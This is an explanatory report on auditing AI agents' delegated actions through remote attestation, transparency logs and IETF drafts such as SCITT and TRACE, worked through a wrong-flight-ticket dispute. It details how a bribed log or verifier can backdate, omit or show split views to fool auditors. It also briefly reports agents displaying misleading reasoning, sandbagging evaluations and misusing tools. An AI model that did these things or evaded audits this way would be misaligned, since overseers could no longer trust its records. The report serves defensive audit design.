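# Verifying AI agent audits when a verifier or transparency log may be compromised

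## What an agent audit relies on and how its supports can fail

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or an organisation. It calls other companies' services, spends money and delegates parts of its task to other agents. An audit examines, after the fact, what the agent did and whether it had permission. The agent operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, and the auditor is whoever examines the records. Because the auditor was not present when the agent acted, the audit depends on those records, which are only as reliable as the machines and companies that made and kept them.

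Engineers have proposed two kinds of service to support those records. A verifier checks what software a machine was running when it produced a record and issues a signed verdict. A transparency log is a record book that lets people detect changes to its past entries. With both, the auditor no longer has to trust the agent operator for everything, but must trust the verifier and the log's operator. An attacker can hack or bribe either one, and the services can also break on their own.

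### Three agents and a wrong ticket

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards. It gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket.

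The user wants a refund and needs to know whom to ask. The user's own agent may have misread the request, the agency's agent may have dropped the word "cheap" when passing it on, or the airline's agent may have sold a different fare from the one requested. Each operator has a reason to blame the other two, and a log entry that reads "payment executed" can't settle the dispute because it doesn't record what the user wanted or what each agent had permission to do.

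In the proposed architecture every participant keeps records of its own behaviour:

- The user's side produces interaction records, which hold the prompt ("book me a cheap flight") and any approvals.
- The agents produce delegation records, which state who handed authority to whom and within what limits, and action records of the calls they made.
- The airline's booking system produces service records. These describe the request as it arrived at the airline's own boundary, whatever the agency's agent reports having sent.

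Another type, the authorisation transition record, captures changes in permission during the task. If the user agreed partway through to pay more, such a record should exist, and the ticket may not be a mistake.

The participants link their records by passing identifiers along with each request. Every record contains an identifier for the whole job and a pointer to the event that prompted it. It can also include the identity of the party on whose behalf the agent acted. No central component joins the records. The auditor starts from the ticket and follows the pointers back to the step where "cheap" became "business class".

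This works if the records are true and complete. But the agency's agent writes the agency's records, and the agency has an interest in the outcome. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for the interaction records and lists ways an agent may stray from what its operator intended. An agent with permission to read files may use its tools to alter a production system. An agent may also display reasoning that differs from the reasoning that produced its actions, or underperform on purpose during an evaluation. A faithful record helps to expose the misuse of tools. It helps less with misleading reasoning, because it only shows what the agent displayed.

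Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore keep the audit store, which holds the records, logically separate from the agent. They argue that an agent that records itself can produce useful data, but that those records alone cannot give a third party evidence that the agent's side is unable to disown later. They also allow a less demanding arrangement in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies to the agent it is dealing with, but they acknowledge that this places more trust in the agent's operator. In the flight example, the agency would then keep its own records.

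### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party what software it is running and in what configuration. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in this procedure. The IETF published it as RFC 9334 in January 2023, and agent auditing borrows its vocabulary. If the booking agency runs its agent on a server that supports attestation, the procedure goes as follows.

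The first step is to measure the software, which means computing each program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. When the server starts, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which can in turn measure the application, in this case the agent. Each layer measures the next one before starting it, and the design must prevent a layer from altering its own measurement, so that a tampered bootloader cannot hide the tampering.

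A protected part of the machine, such as a security chip, signs these measurements with a key that the measured software cannot access. The signed measurements are the evidence, and RFC 9334 calls the machine that produced them the attester.

The verifier receives the evidence but needs three other inputs to appraise it. The first is an endorsement, a signed statement in which someone, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's key or capabilities. Without one, anybody could invent a key and use it to sign made-up measurements. The second is a set of reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce. The third is an appraisal policy, the verifier owner's rules for comparing the evidence with those values. For example, a policy might require an exact match with one reference value or accept any value from an approved set.

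The verifier applies the policy and signs an attestation result, which may be a yes or no, or a longer list of claims about the machine. The party that relies on the result, which RFC 9334 calls the relying party, then applies its own policy. In the flight dispute, the relying party is the auditor, who might accept the agency's records only if the result names a particular version of the agent.

The route that evidence takes affects what an auditor can check. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and presents that result to the relying party, which never handles the evidence. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz let an audit record carry the evidence, the attestation result or a reference to either. An auditor who finds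 only a result in the agency's records can check little beyond the verifier's signature on it.

Evidence can also become outdated, because a machine may change right after producing it. The verifier can send the machine an unpredictable number to sign together with the measurements, which proves that the signature is no older than the number. The parties can also use trustworthy clocks, or markers that a separate service distributes at intervals. All three methods reduce the uncertainty about timing but don't remove it. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may have collected its values long before signing them, such as at start-up. If the agency's server started on Monday and the agent bought the ticket on Thursday, freshly signed evidence may still describe Monday's software.

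Attestation can show that the agency ran the approved version of its agent, which rules out the agency swapping in a different program and presenting that program's records as the work of the approved one. But even with perfect attestation, the approved version may still make a bad choice, since a language model does not reliably give the same output twice.

The procedure also shifts trust to the verifier without removing the need for it. A verifier is convenient because the relying party needs a trust relationship with only one entity instead of with every manufacturer and software publisher. RFC 9334 states the assumption behind this arrangement, which is that nobody has compromised the verifier between the time the relying party came to trust its key and the time the machine created the evidence. It suggests that, for more assurance, the verifier first attest to its own state. The relying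 party must then appraise the verifier's evidence itself, using reference values and endorsements for the verifier, so the same problem recurs one level up.

### How a transparency log works

Attestation concerns the machine behind a record, so it doesn't prevent an agency from replacing an honest record after a complaint arrives. A transparency log addresses that problem. The web already uses such logs for the certificates that certification authorities issue, which let a browser check whose site it has reached. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public logs that let anyone notice a suspect certificate and check the logs themselves. For agent records, Kühlewind and Birkholz would use SCITT, an IETF architecture for logs of signed statements.

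Such a log arranges its entries in a hash tree. Take a log with eight entries, and let entry 7 be the delegation record in which the booking agency's agent passes the job on to the airline's agent. The log hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains:

```
                         root
                 /                  \
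            h1234                    h5678
           /      \                 /      \
        h12        h34           h56        h78
       /   \      /   \         /   \      /   \
     h1    h2   h3    h4      h5    h6   h7    h8
```

Here h78 is the hash of h7 and h8 together, h5678 is the hash of h56 and h78, and so on up to the root. The log's operator signs the root and the number of entries, and this signed summary is called the tree head. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

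Now suppose an auditor holds the agency's delegation record and a tree head, and wants to know whether the record is in the log. The auditor does not need the other seven entries. Three hashes are enough: h8, h56 and h1234. The auditor computes

1. h7, by hashing the record;
2. h78, from h7 and the supplied h8;
3. h5678, from the supplied h56 and h78;
4. the root, from the supplied h1234 and h5678.

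If the result equals the root in the tree head, the record is in the log. The three supplied hashes are the inclusion proof. To fake a proof, the log's operator would have to find other data that hashes to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a sound hash function.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one record among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the common size of 32 bytes per hash. An operator can attach the proof to the receipt it returns when it registers a record, and the agent can store the receipt next to the record for years.

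An inclusion proof ties a record to a single tree head. As the log grows, the auditor also wants a consistency proof, which shows that the operator has only added entries and has not rewritten earlier ones. Suppose the auditor kept the tree head for six entries, whose root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator now presents the tree head for eight entries and supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor recomputes the old root from h1234 and h56, then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get the new root. If both roots match the tree heads, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the certificate standard, states that a hash tree can efficiently prove that one state of the log is a superset of an earlier state.

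Neither proof shows whether a record is true. If the agency's agent registered a false delegation record within a second of sending the real instruction, the log preserves the false record unaltered. Both proofs also start from a tree head that the auditor already holds, and the log's operator supplies the tree heads.

### The failures to test for

A verifier can fail in three ways that matter for an audit, and a log in four. Causes include a stolen key, a bribed employee and a software bug, and the auditor often cannot tell which is responsible.

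| Failure | What happens | In the flight dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier approves bad evidence | It signs a favourable result for a machine that runs altered software | A modified agency agent that steers customers to dear fares passes as the approved one |
| Verifier rejects good evidence | It signs an unfavourable result for a machine in an approved state | The user's own agent looks tampered with, and the agency blames it |
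| Verifier works from false reference values | It compares correctly, against the wrong measurements | Somebody has put the modified agent's hash on the approved list |
| Log omits a record | The operator never enters a record that it received | The user's request for a cheap fare is missing |
| Log delays a record | The operator enters it late | The agency's delegation record appears only after the complaint |
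| Log backdates a record | The operator gives it too early a date | An "approval" of business class, written after the complaint, bears a date before the purchase |
| Log shows a split view | The operator presents different histories to different people | Two auditors read different versions of the agency's instruction |

False reference values have their own row because an attacker can change the values a verifier compares against even when its software is sound, its key is safe and its signature is genuine. Inspecting the verifier's software more closely will not reveal the change. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who can alter the policies, endorsements or reference values can undermine the whole process.

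Wrongful rejection is easy to underrate because it looks like caution, but an attacker can use it to discredit the user's agent. By default, a relying party does not assume a machine is in good order until an attestation result supports it. The attacker can therefore corrupt the result or take the verifier offline so that no result arrives.

How well a user can prove an omission depends on what the log's operator sent back. If the operator issued a signed receipt and then left the record out, the user can produce the receipt and demand an inclusion proof. The same IETF draft on certificate logs treats a similar failure, where a log cannot support its signed timestamp with a proof, as evidence that the log has operated incorrectly. If the operator never answered, the user has nothing signed to show, and others cannot distinguish the omission from a network fault or a record that was never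 sent. A delay can also be attributed to the network, since Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the system where they arose, "or as soon as network conditions permit".

The hash tree limits backdating, but only for people who kept old tree heads. If the user's auditor holds a tree head from the day of the purchase, the log's operator cannot insert a new record among the entries it covers, because the consistency proof would fail. The operator can still append the record at the end with a false date, and an auditor who reads the date but ignores the record's position will not notice the backdating. If nobody kept a tree head from around that time, the operator has much more freedom to backdate records.

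A split view gets past all these checks. Return to the log at six entries, when the user's auditor and the airline's auditor both held the same tree head. The booking agency now wants to tell the user that it passed on the request for a cheap fare, and to tell the airline that the customer wanted business class. It signs two versions of entry 7, and the log's operator cooperates:

```
                  Tree head for entries 1 to 6
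                  (both auditors hold this one)
                     /                     \
   Shown to the user's auditor     Shown to the airline's auditor
   ---------------------------     ------------------------------
   7   "cheapest fare"             7*  "business class"
   8   an unrelated record         8   the same unrelated record

   signed root A                   signed root B
```

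Each auditor asks for an inclusion proof for the agency's instruction and gets a valid one. The three hashes supplied (h8, h56 and h1234) are identical in the two cases, since only entry 7 and the hashes above it differ. Each auditor also gets a valid consistency proof from six entries to eight. The user's auditor concludes that the airline made the mistake, while the airline's auditor concludes that the airline delivered what the agency ordered.

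Roots A and B differ, although the operator signed both as summaries of eight entries. An honest log never produces such a pair, so anyone who holds both tree heads can prove the misconduct to a third party. No later tree head can extend both histories, so the operator can hide the deception only if the two auditors never compare tree heads. The pair does not show which instruction the agency really sent to the airline. For that, the auditors need other evidence, such as the airline's own record of the request.

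### What the draft assumes about verifiers and logs

In the architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz describe, each participant generates records and passes along the identifiers that link them. A deployment may add attestation, a transparency log, both or neither, depending on how strong its auditors need the evidence to be. The architecture is meant to help an auditor prove afterward what happened. Using the records to stop a bad purchase in progress is outside its scope.

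Their security section is short, and they write that a detailed threat analysis is still to come. They place no trust in the agent, since its behaviour is what the auditor is examining, and some in the audit store, because the services' own records and the log can corroborate what it holds. They add that "neither a single Verifier nor a single Transparency Service is assumed sufficient". They write that anyone who needs protection against a compromise of either should appraise the evidence again, using independent reference values and endorsements, and also register the records with several transparency services and verify "mutual consistency in each case", a phrase they leave undefined.

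That passage is hard to reconcile with an earlier one, where they call the log's sequence of statements "non-equivocating" and write that no auditor with read access can receive an inconsistent view of the history. The split view described above is such an inconsistency, and a hash tree with a signed root does not prevent it. Read charitably, the earlier passage describes a log that works and the later one a log that has failed, but a reader who stopped at the earlier passage would still think one log is enough. One of the specifications they propose to write is a receipt format that would let auditors check a registration "independently of any single Transparency Service", so they evidently recognize the problem, but nobody has yet specified a solution.

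Their treatment of independence has a similar tension. They write that accountability requires an auditing service independent of the parties it records, yet they also allow the machine that hosts an agent to record that agent. This is simpler to deploy but allows the recorder and agent to collude. To address this, they propose using an independent recorder or registering in a transparency log. The second remedy relies on the log again, and a log can only preserve what the recorder submits.

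Storing whole conversations in a transparency log can compromise privacy, because the log may have many readers and a conversation with a travel agent, for example, holds names, dates and perhaps card details. The paper therefore calls for formats that let a log hold only the hash of a conversation, while the text stays elsewhere under access controls. An auditor then needs both the hash and the text. If the booking agency deletes the text, the log still proves that the agency registered something on that day, but nobody can recover the text from the hash.

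Kühlewind and Birkholz name three cases that their architecture does not solve, and all of them could arise over the ticket:

- A hostile service may refuse to record what happened at its boundary. If the airline keeps no record of the fare that the agency's agent requested, no verifier or log can supply one.
- The operators of all the roles may collude. If the agency, the airline, the verifier and the log work together, or belong to one owner, they can agree on a false story and sign every part of it.
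- The model behind the agent may be misaligned, in the sense that it pursues something other than what the user wants. The agency's agent might run approved software, keep honest records and still prefer expensive tickets. The audit could show that it bought one, and the software that made it do so would pass attestation.

Adding verifiers and logs helps with none of the three directly, except that collusion gets harder as the number of separate parties grows.

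### The draft's standing at the IETF

The design is described in an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit, and is not a standard. No IETF working group has adopted the draft. The first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), appeared in May. The September revision dropped "AI" from the title and presents the design as a general one for complex delegated work, with AI agents as the main use.

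Later in May the authors sought a working group. The usual first step is a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, which Wood, in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*, describes as an initial, community-wide discussion of a topic that may be ripe for new work. Some BoFs test whether there is enough agreement, energy and focus to charter a group. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested one of this kind, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents and an expected attendance of 100. The request was marked "Declined" on 6 July 2026, and the document history in the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) gives no reason. The Vienna meeting later that month did not include the session, although three of the five BoFs that the IETF (2026) lists there concerned communication and coordination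 among AI agents.

The proposal got a session at the next IETF meeting, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. The agenda allotted 90 minutes. Kühlewind had ten minutes to present the architecture, three other speakers presented use cases, and the largest block, half an hour, went to open discussion of the scope and the proposed charter. The chairs ruled out presentations of solution drafts. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) lists the session among those that made identifying agents a recurring theme of the week, and says that Internet standards groups have worked on delegation and accountability for decades. The September revision expires on 11 March 2027 unless its authors update or replace it before then.

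## The case for one accountable verifier and one independent log

Kühlewind and Birkholz advise anyone who fears a compromised verifier or log to use more than one. An agent operator who has to pay for the extra services could fairly object that many operators don't yet have even one. On this view, one of each is enough. The operator should have an outside company keep its log, have one verifier vouch for its machines, protect the keys of both services, and settle by contract who pays when either fails.

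### Why two services might be enough

Suppose the booking agency keeps its agent's records in its own database. After the complaint, an employee changes "business class" to "cheapest fare" in the recorded instruction to the airline. The user's auditor has no way to notice. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes logs held by operators as changeable by the operator, not vouched for by any third party, and not designed for outsiders to check. An undated post on a European Commission forum, *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, claims that this is true of almost all agent logging.

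Neither source surveys operators' logs, and both authors have an interest in the conclusion. The forum post promotes its author's checking tool. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, publishes its record format openly but keeps its custody infrastructure proprietary, according to the companion *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026). The sources' point about operators' logs doesn't depend on a survey, because whoever controls a database can edit it. But any estimate of how many agent operators have moved beyond such logs would be a guess.

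One outside log stops the easiest fraud, the employee's edit. A second log stops a harder one, but it helps only if the company running the first log lies or loses control of its systems. Each additional service also needs its own contract and connection to the agent, and receives some information about the agent's customers. Emirdag notes that even someone who can't read the records can infer from their times and numbering how often an agent acts.

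The clearest advantage of a single log is that one operator is responsible for the record. The flight dispute began with three companies blaming one another. If three logs hold three versions of the agency's instruction, the user has three more companies to question. With a single log, an operator that issued a receipt and then lost the record cannot blame anyone else.

### How a record gets its receipt

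Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is the IETF architecture that most of these proposals build on. Its designers had software supply chains in mind, where a company might sign a list of the components in a program, but the log doesn't need to understand what it registers. The agency's delegation record would pass through it like this:

1. The agency, which SCITT calls the issuer, signs the record and adds its own identity and an identifier for the subject, here the agent. The result is a signed statement.
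2. The log's operator checks the signature and the agency's identity against a list of authorities it accepts.
3. It applies its registration policy, a set of further conditions. A travel log might admit only accredited agencies.
4. It adds the statement to the log.
5. It returns a receipt, which the agency stores with the statement.

In the last draft of the architecture, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025) compare this to notarisation. The comparison fits because a notary confirms who signed a document and when, but doesn't vouch for what it says. The final text, the IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, adds that issuers can register some statements and hold back others. It therefore advises relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. An auditor following that advice would reject a delegation record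 that the agency produced from its own files without such a receipt.

The log's operator must register the policy as an entry in the log. The operator may change the policy at any time, but the log's history will show the change. The operator must also keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks that applied when the log admitted a record. An auditor could therefore find out whether the log had admitted a record from an unaccredited agency.

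Anyone with the log operator's public key can check a receipt without contacting the log, so receipts can still be checked after the operator has closed. The IETF's SCITT text requires a relying party to trust the issuer of at least one receipt and lets it stop after checking one. Using a single log therefore conforms to SCITT.

The architecture became RFC 9943 in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track. The working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, shows that the interface for submitting statements is with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication. The IETF's steering group is due to consider a receipt format on 17 December. The list also has 39 related documents, many of which adapt SCITT to AI agents. Anyone may submit such a draft, so the number is a sign of interest rather than agreement.

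### An outside custodian for the operator's records

Emirdag's draft is one of those adaptations and comes closest to the simple design. It dates from April 2026 and was revised in October. In the April version, the agent operator issues the records and an independent "evidence custodian" runs the log. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does. Emirdag writes that if one company fills both roles, the protection against tampering is void.

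The operator must produce exactly one record for every material action, meaning one that moves money, makes or changes a contract, touches regulated data, materially affects someone's rights or commits another system to something hard to undo. Buying the ticket qualifies. The record holds hashes of what the agent received and produced, the calls it made to other services, and the permissions it had at the time. It also has a field for the customer's constraints, such as a maximum price. Filling in that field would settle much of the flight dispute, but it is optional.

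Each agent has its own hash chain, in which every record contains a hash that depends on the record before it. With ‖ meaning "joined to", the operator computes:

```
content hash = SHA-256(record)

chain hash   = SHA-256(content hash ‖ previous chain hash
                       ‖ time of action ‖ agent identifier)
```

The operator also gives each record a sequence number, one higher than the last, and signs the whole record. An auditor checks that the record matches its content hash, the chain hash is correct, the operator's signature is valid, and the sequence number directly follows the previous one. A gap in the numbering counts as a failure. The custodian checks the chain and the numbering before admitting a record, and rejects any record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its stated capture time.

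This completeness rule is a good reason to prefer one log. A custodian who receives every record can see at once that number 41 is missing. If the operator spreads its records over several logs, each log will have gaps even when no record is missing. The draft also lets the custodian assign the numbers. If the custodian does, the agent's software must wait for an answer before it can finish the next record. At an illustrative 50 milliseconds per answer, one agent could log at most 20 actions a second. Two custodians would have to agree on each number before assigning it, which would take longer.

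The rule detects less than its name suggests, because a gap appears only if a record received a number and then disappeared. Emirdag writes that a gap gives evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the software that captures the actions, but if the agency's software never records its call to the airline, no number is missing. The agency also chooses its agents' identifiers, so it could run the awkward purchases under a second identifier with its own chain, and the first chain would look complete.

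Backdating also remains possible. The custodian checks that the capture time is recent and that the stated action time is not after it, but not that the two are close together. It would therefore admit a late "approval" of business class with a false action time and a true capture time. An attentive auditor would notice the gap.

Emirdag also claims that the chain hash in the receipt gives the same guarantee as an inclusion proof from a hash tree. The chain hash does fix the record's position, but to show that a record comes before a later one, an auditor has to recompute every link between them. If a million records follow it, that takes a million steps, compared with about 20 hashes in a tree.

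### What a TRACE record contains

Emirdag's draft covers the log but does not address what software produced the records. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) addresses that question. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing (the use of hardware that shields running programs from the machine's owner), developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August (Linux Foundation, 2026). The foundation provides neutral governance, and the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work.

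*TRACE v0.1* (2026), the specification's package page, prints a sample record for an agent that processes payments. It is a single signed file. Applied to the booking agency, its main parts would tell an auditor the following:

| Part of the record | Content in the sample | Use in the flight dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the model's weights | Which model the agency claims to have used |
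| Runtime | Type of protected hardware and a measurement of the software | Whether the approved software ran |
| Policy | Hash of the rules and whether the system enforced them | Which spending limits applied, if the agency hands over the rules |
| Tool transcript | A hash and the number of calls (three) | Whether a transcript produced later is the original |
| Appraisal | The verdict "affirming", the verifier's address and its policy | That one verifier accepted the machine |
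| Transparency | One link to a registry entry | Where to look for the registered record |

The verifier appraises the machine, and the auditor checks the signature on the file and looks up the registry entry. According to the package page, every field can be verified independently, without contacting the issuer. But checking some fields takes material that the record doesn't hold, such as the transcript and the rules, which appear only as hashes. If the agency rents its model from another company over the network, the agency's own server cannot measure the weights, so the auditor has to trust the other company for the hash in that field.

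The sample names one verifier and one registry entry. Neither the package page nor the Linux Foundation's announcement requires a second verifier or a second entry. As published, TRACE therefore fits the simple design of one appraisal and one registration, in a format any auditor can read.

*Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that with general adoption "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". A TRACE record for the ticket would prove that an approved program made three calls under a certain set of rules, but only the transcript would show whether one of those calls dropped the word "cheap". Version 0.1 of TRACE is a preview that may change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE package in ten weeks,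 but some may be automated, and the figure doesn't show that anyone has used TRACE in an audit.

### What the EU AI Act asks of logs

A single independent log already goes beyond what the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, the only ones its logging duties cover. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Neither article requires an outside custodian, a signature or a receipt, so a provider can meet both with a log in its own database.

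The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, so a provider has to check the text in force to see which date applies.

Emirdag links the draft's records to Article 12 as tamper-resistant logging, although the article does not call for tamper resistance, and adds that the mapping is illustrative and does not claim compliance. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* argues that records are useless in a dispute unless a stranger can check them, and that the Act therefore requires checkable evidence even where its wording requires only records. That is an argument about what the law should achieve. It would not help the user with the wrong ticket anyway, because the Act does not list booking flights as high-risk. Emirdag expects demand for custody to come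 mainly from credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, which the Act does list.

### Does a receipt guarantee one history?

The simple design depends on everyone seeing the same log entries. Emirdag treats this as settled, writing in the draft that SCITT guarantees that nobody can show two relying parties different versions of the same chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz make a similar claim in one passage but doubt it in another.

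The split view over the ticket works against Emirdag's hash chain too. Suppose the last undisputed record on the agency's chain has sequence number 6. The agency signs two records with number 7, and both contain the chain hash of record 6. One contains "cheapest fare" and the other "business class". The custodian, whom the agency has bribed, issues a receipt for each record and shows each auditor only one of the two records.

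| Check | User's auditor ("cheapest fare") | Airline's auditor ("business class") |
|---|---|---|
| Record matches its content hash | Pass | Pass |
| Chain hash follows from record 6 | Pass | Pass |
| Agency's signature is valid | Pass | Pass |
| Number 7 follows number 6 | Pass | Pass |
| Custodian's receipt is valid | Pass | Pass |

All ten results are correct. Each auditor has checked everything the draft requires, yet the two hold contradictory records. Checking the receipt offline doesn't help. Asking the custodian for a fresh copy of the chain wouldn't help either, because the custodian would send each auditor the version that matches their record.

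The guarantee has a narrower meaning in the SCITT standard. The IETF text requires a log's data structure to provide non-equivocation, the absence of a split view. It places the security review of particular data structures out of scope and mentions that some might support consistency proofs. A log that shows a split view therefore violates the standard, but the auditor can't tell from a receipt whether the log that issued it complies.

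The standard also says that any auditor with read access can easily pinpoint an inconsistency. This is true if the auditor has a receipt that contradicts the copy it is given. The airline's auditor will not find the inconsistency, because its receipt and copy both come from the "business class" version.

Emirdag's security section is more careful than the introduction. Emirdag assumes there that the custodian is honest, and concedes that an operator and a custodian who collude can fabricate records, and that anyone relying solely on that custodian's receipts would not detect it. Emirdag calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". The guarantee therefore only restates the assumption that the custodian is honest.

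In the simple design's favor, the hash chain still makes fraud harder for the custodian. The custodian cannot forge the agency's signature, so it cannot invent a second record 7 on its own. It also cannot remove a record from the middle, because the next record contains a hash that the agency signed. Acting alone, it can only hide the newest records, for instance by showing the airline's auditor a chain that ends at number 6. The forum post suggests a partial remedy, a final marker that shows where an agent's run ended. Plain SCITT does not require issuers to chain their statements, so a dishonest log can omit a single entry from one auditor's copy without the agency's help.

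A dispute may also bring the two versions together. If the user sues the airline, each side will produce its record and receipt, and the court will see two receipts for number 7. That protects the user only if the dispute reaches court. A refund desk that checks its own auditor's file will reject the claim without seeing the other receipt.

### Hardened keys, attested hardware and liability

Keeping the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without ever revealing the key, would not have stopped the bribed custodian from issuing both receipts for number 7. Defenders of one log can reply that the custodian in this story is too easy to corrupt, because Emirdag requires these modules. They do prevent an intruder who copies the custodian's files from issuing receipts somewhere else. But a module signs whatever its authorised user submits, and the custodian was the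 authorised user.

Attested hardware could close that gap. The log's software runs in a protected part of the machine, and only the approved version of that software can use the signing key. If the code is written never to sign two different entries for the same position, the custodian's staff cannot make it do so. One sentence in the IETF standard allows logs to combine trusted hardware, consensus protocols and cryptographic evidence. The receipt format that the steering group is due to consider in December is for CCF, Microsoft's framework for running ledgers on such hardware.

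This is the strongest of the three replies, because it prevents a split view where a key module or a contract can only discourage one. It has its own weak points:

- The software must remember what it has signed. A custodian could restore the machine from a backup made after entry 6, and the approved program, with no memory of the first entry 7, would sign another. The design needs a counter that survives restarts, or several machines that must agree.
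- The auditor needs proof that the log runs the approved software, so somebody must appraise the log's own evidence. If the verifier that vouches for the agency's server also vouches for the log, one compromised verifier can defeat both protections.
- The hardware must hold, and researchers have broken several products of this kind.

Legal liability gives the custodian a financial reason to refuse a bribe. A custodian who cares only about money will refuse a bribe B if q × D is greater than B, where D is the damages the custodian would owe and q is the probability that someone discovers the split view. Suppose the agency overcharges 5,000 customers by €400 each and offers the custodian half of the resulting €2 million. With damages of €10 million, the custodian refuses if q is above 10%. Raising the damages to €100 million lowers that threshold to 1%. But if every auditor checks alone, q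 is close to zero, and no realistic damages would be large enough to deter the custodian.

The documents also don't supply the liability that the simple design relies on. The IETF standard says that its proofs can be used to hold a log accountable, but it leaves liability out of scope. Emirdag defines custody as holding records without liability for the transactions or decisions they describe, so the custodian would be responsible for keeping the agency's records safe but not for the price of the ticket. The parties would have to write any further liability into a contract, and the user, who has no contract with the custodian, might have no claim under it.

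A log operator caught with two conflicting receipts can still claim that someone stole its key. The IETF standard provides for such thefts by letting the operator roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts under a new key. Honest operators need this procedure, but a dishonest one could use it to discard awkward entries and blame an intruder. That excuse is harder to believe if the key has never left a hardware module, which is a stronger reason to use such modules than the protection they give against bribery.

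Even so, the two receipts prove that something went wrong at the log. But a verifier that wrongly approves the agency's server signs only one verdict, and nothing else in the file contradicts it. To challenge that verdict, an auditor needs the evidence behind it. The sample TRACE record includes the software's measurement and the verifier's conclusion, but not the signed hardware report the verifier worked from.

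## Re-checking the evidence against independent reference values and endorsements

An auditor who has only a record like TRACE's sample has to trust the verifier's verdict. If the booking agency had also kept the signed hardware report, the auditor could repeat the verifier's appraisal and accept the verdict only if the evidence supports it. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend this re-appraisal but don't give a procedure for it.

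An auditor can reasonably be expected to appraise evidence itself, because it has more time and fewer cases than most relying parties. The usual objection is that appraisal is too hard for most people. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft format for publishing reference values and endorsements, calls it "unrealistic" to expect every relying party to appraise evidence, and gives that as the reason for having verifiers. This is true of the user with the wrong ticket, and of an airline that has a second to decide whether to accept an agent's request.

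An auditor also doesn't have to re-check every record. Suppose a verifier wrongly approved 300 of the agency's records, and the auditor re-checks a random 1% of all records. The chance of missing all 300 is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The sample would probably miss a single bad verdict, but if someone complains, the auditor knows which record to open.

### The procedure

1. Obtain the original evidence. This includes the signed measurements, the certificates for the key that signed them, the nonce (the unpredictable number that the verifier sent) and the event log, which lists what the machine measured and in what order.
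2. Check the signature on the measurements, then the chain of certificates from the device's key up to the manufacturer's root key. Get the root key from the manufacturer directly.
3. Check that the signed nonce is the one the verifier issued for that session, or that a trustworthy timestamp falls close to the purchase.
4. Replay the event log: repeat the machine's hash calculation entry by entry, and check that the result equals the signed measurement.
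5. Compare each entry with reference values from a source other than the verifier.
6. Apply the auditor's own policy. The verifier may accept any of the agent's last three releases, while the auditor may refuse one that has a known flaw.
7. Compare the outcome with the verifier's verdict, and find the reason for any difference.

Somebody has to save the evidence at the time of the purchase in June, because the machine cannot produce it in December. Kühlewind and Birkholz don't require a record to include the evidence, but they write that its absence matters to the audit and that the record can note the absence. An agency that keeps only verdicts therefore breaks no rule in their draft, but nobody can appraise the evidence again.

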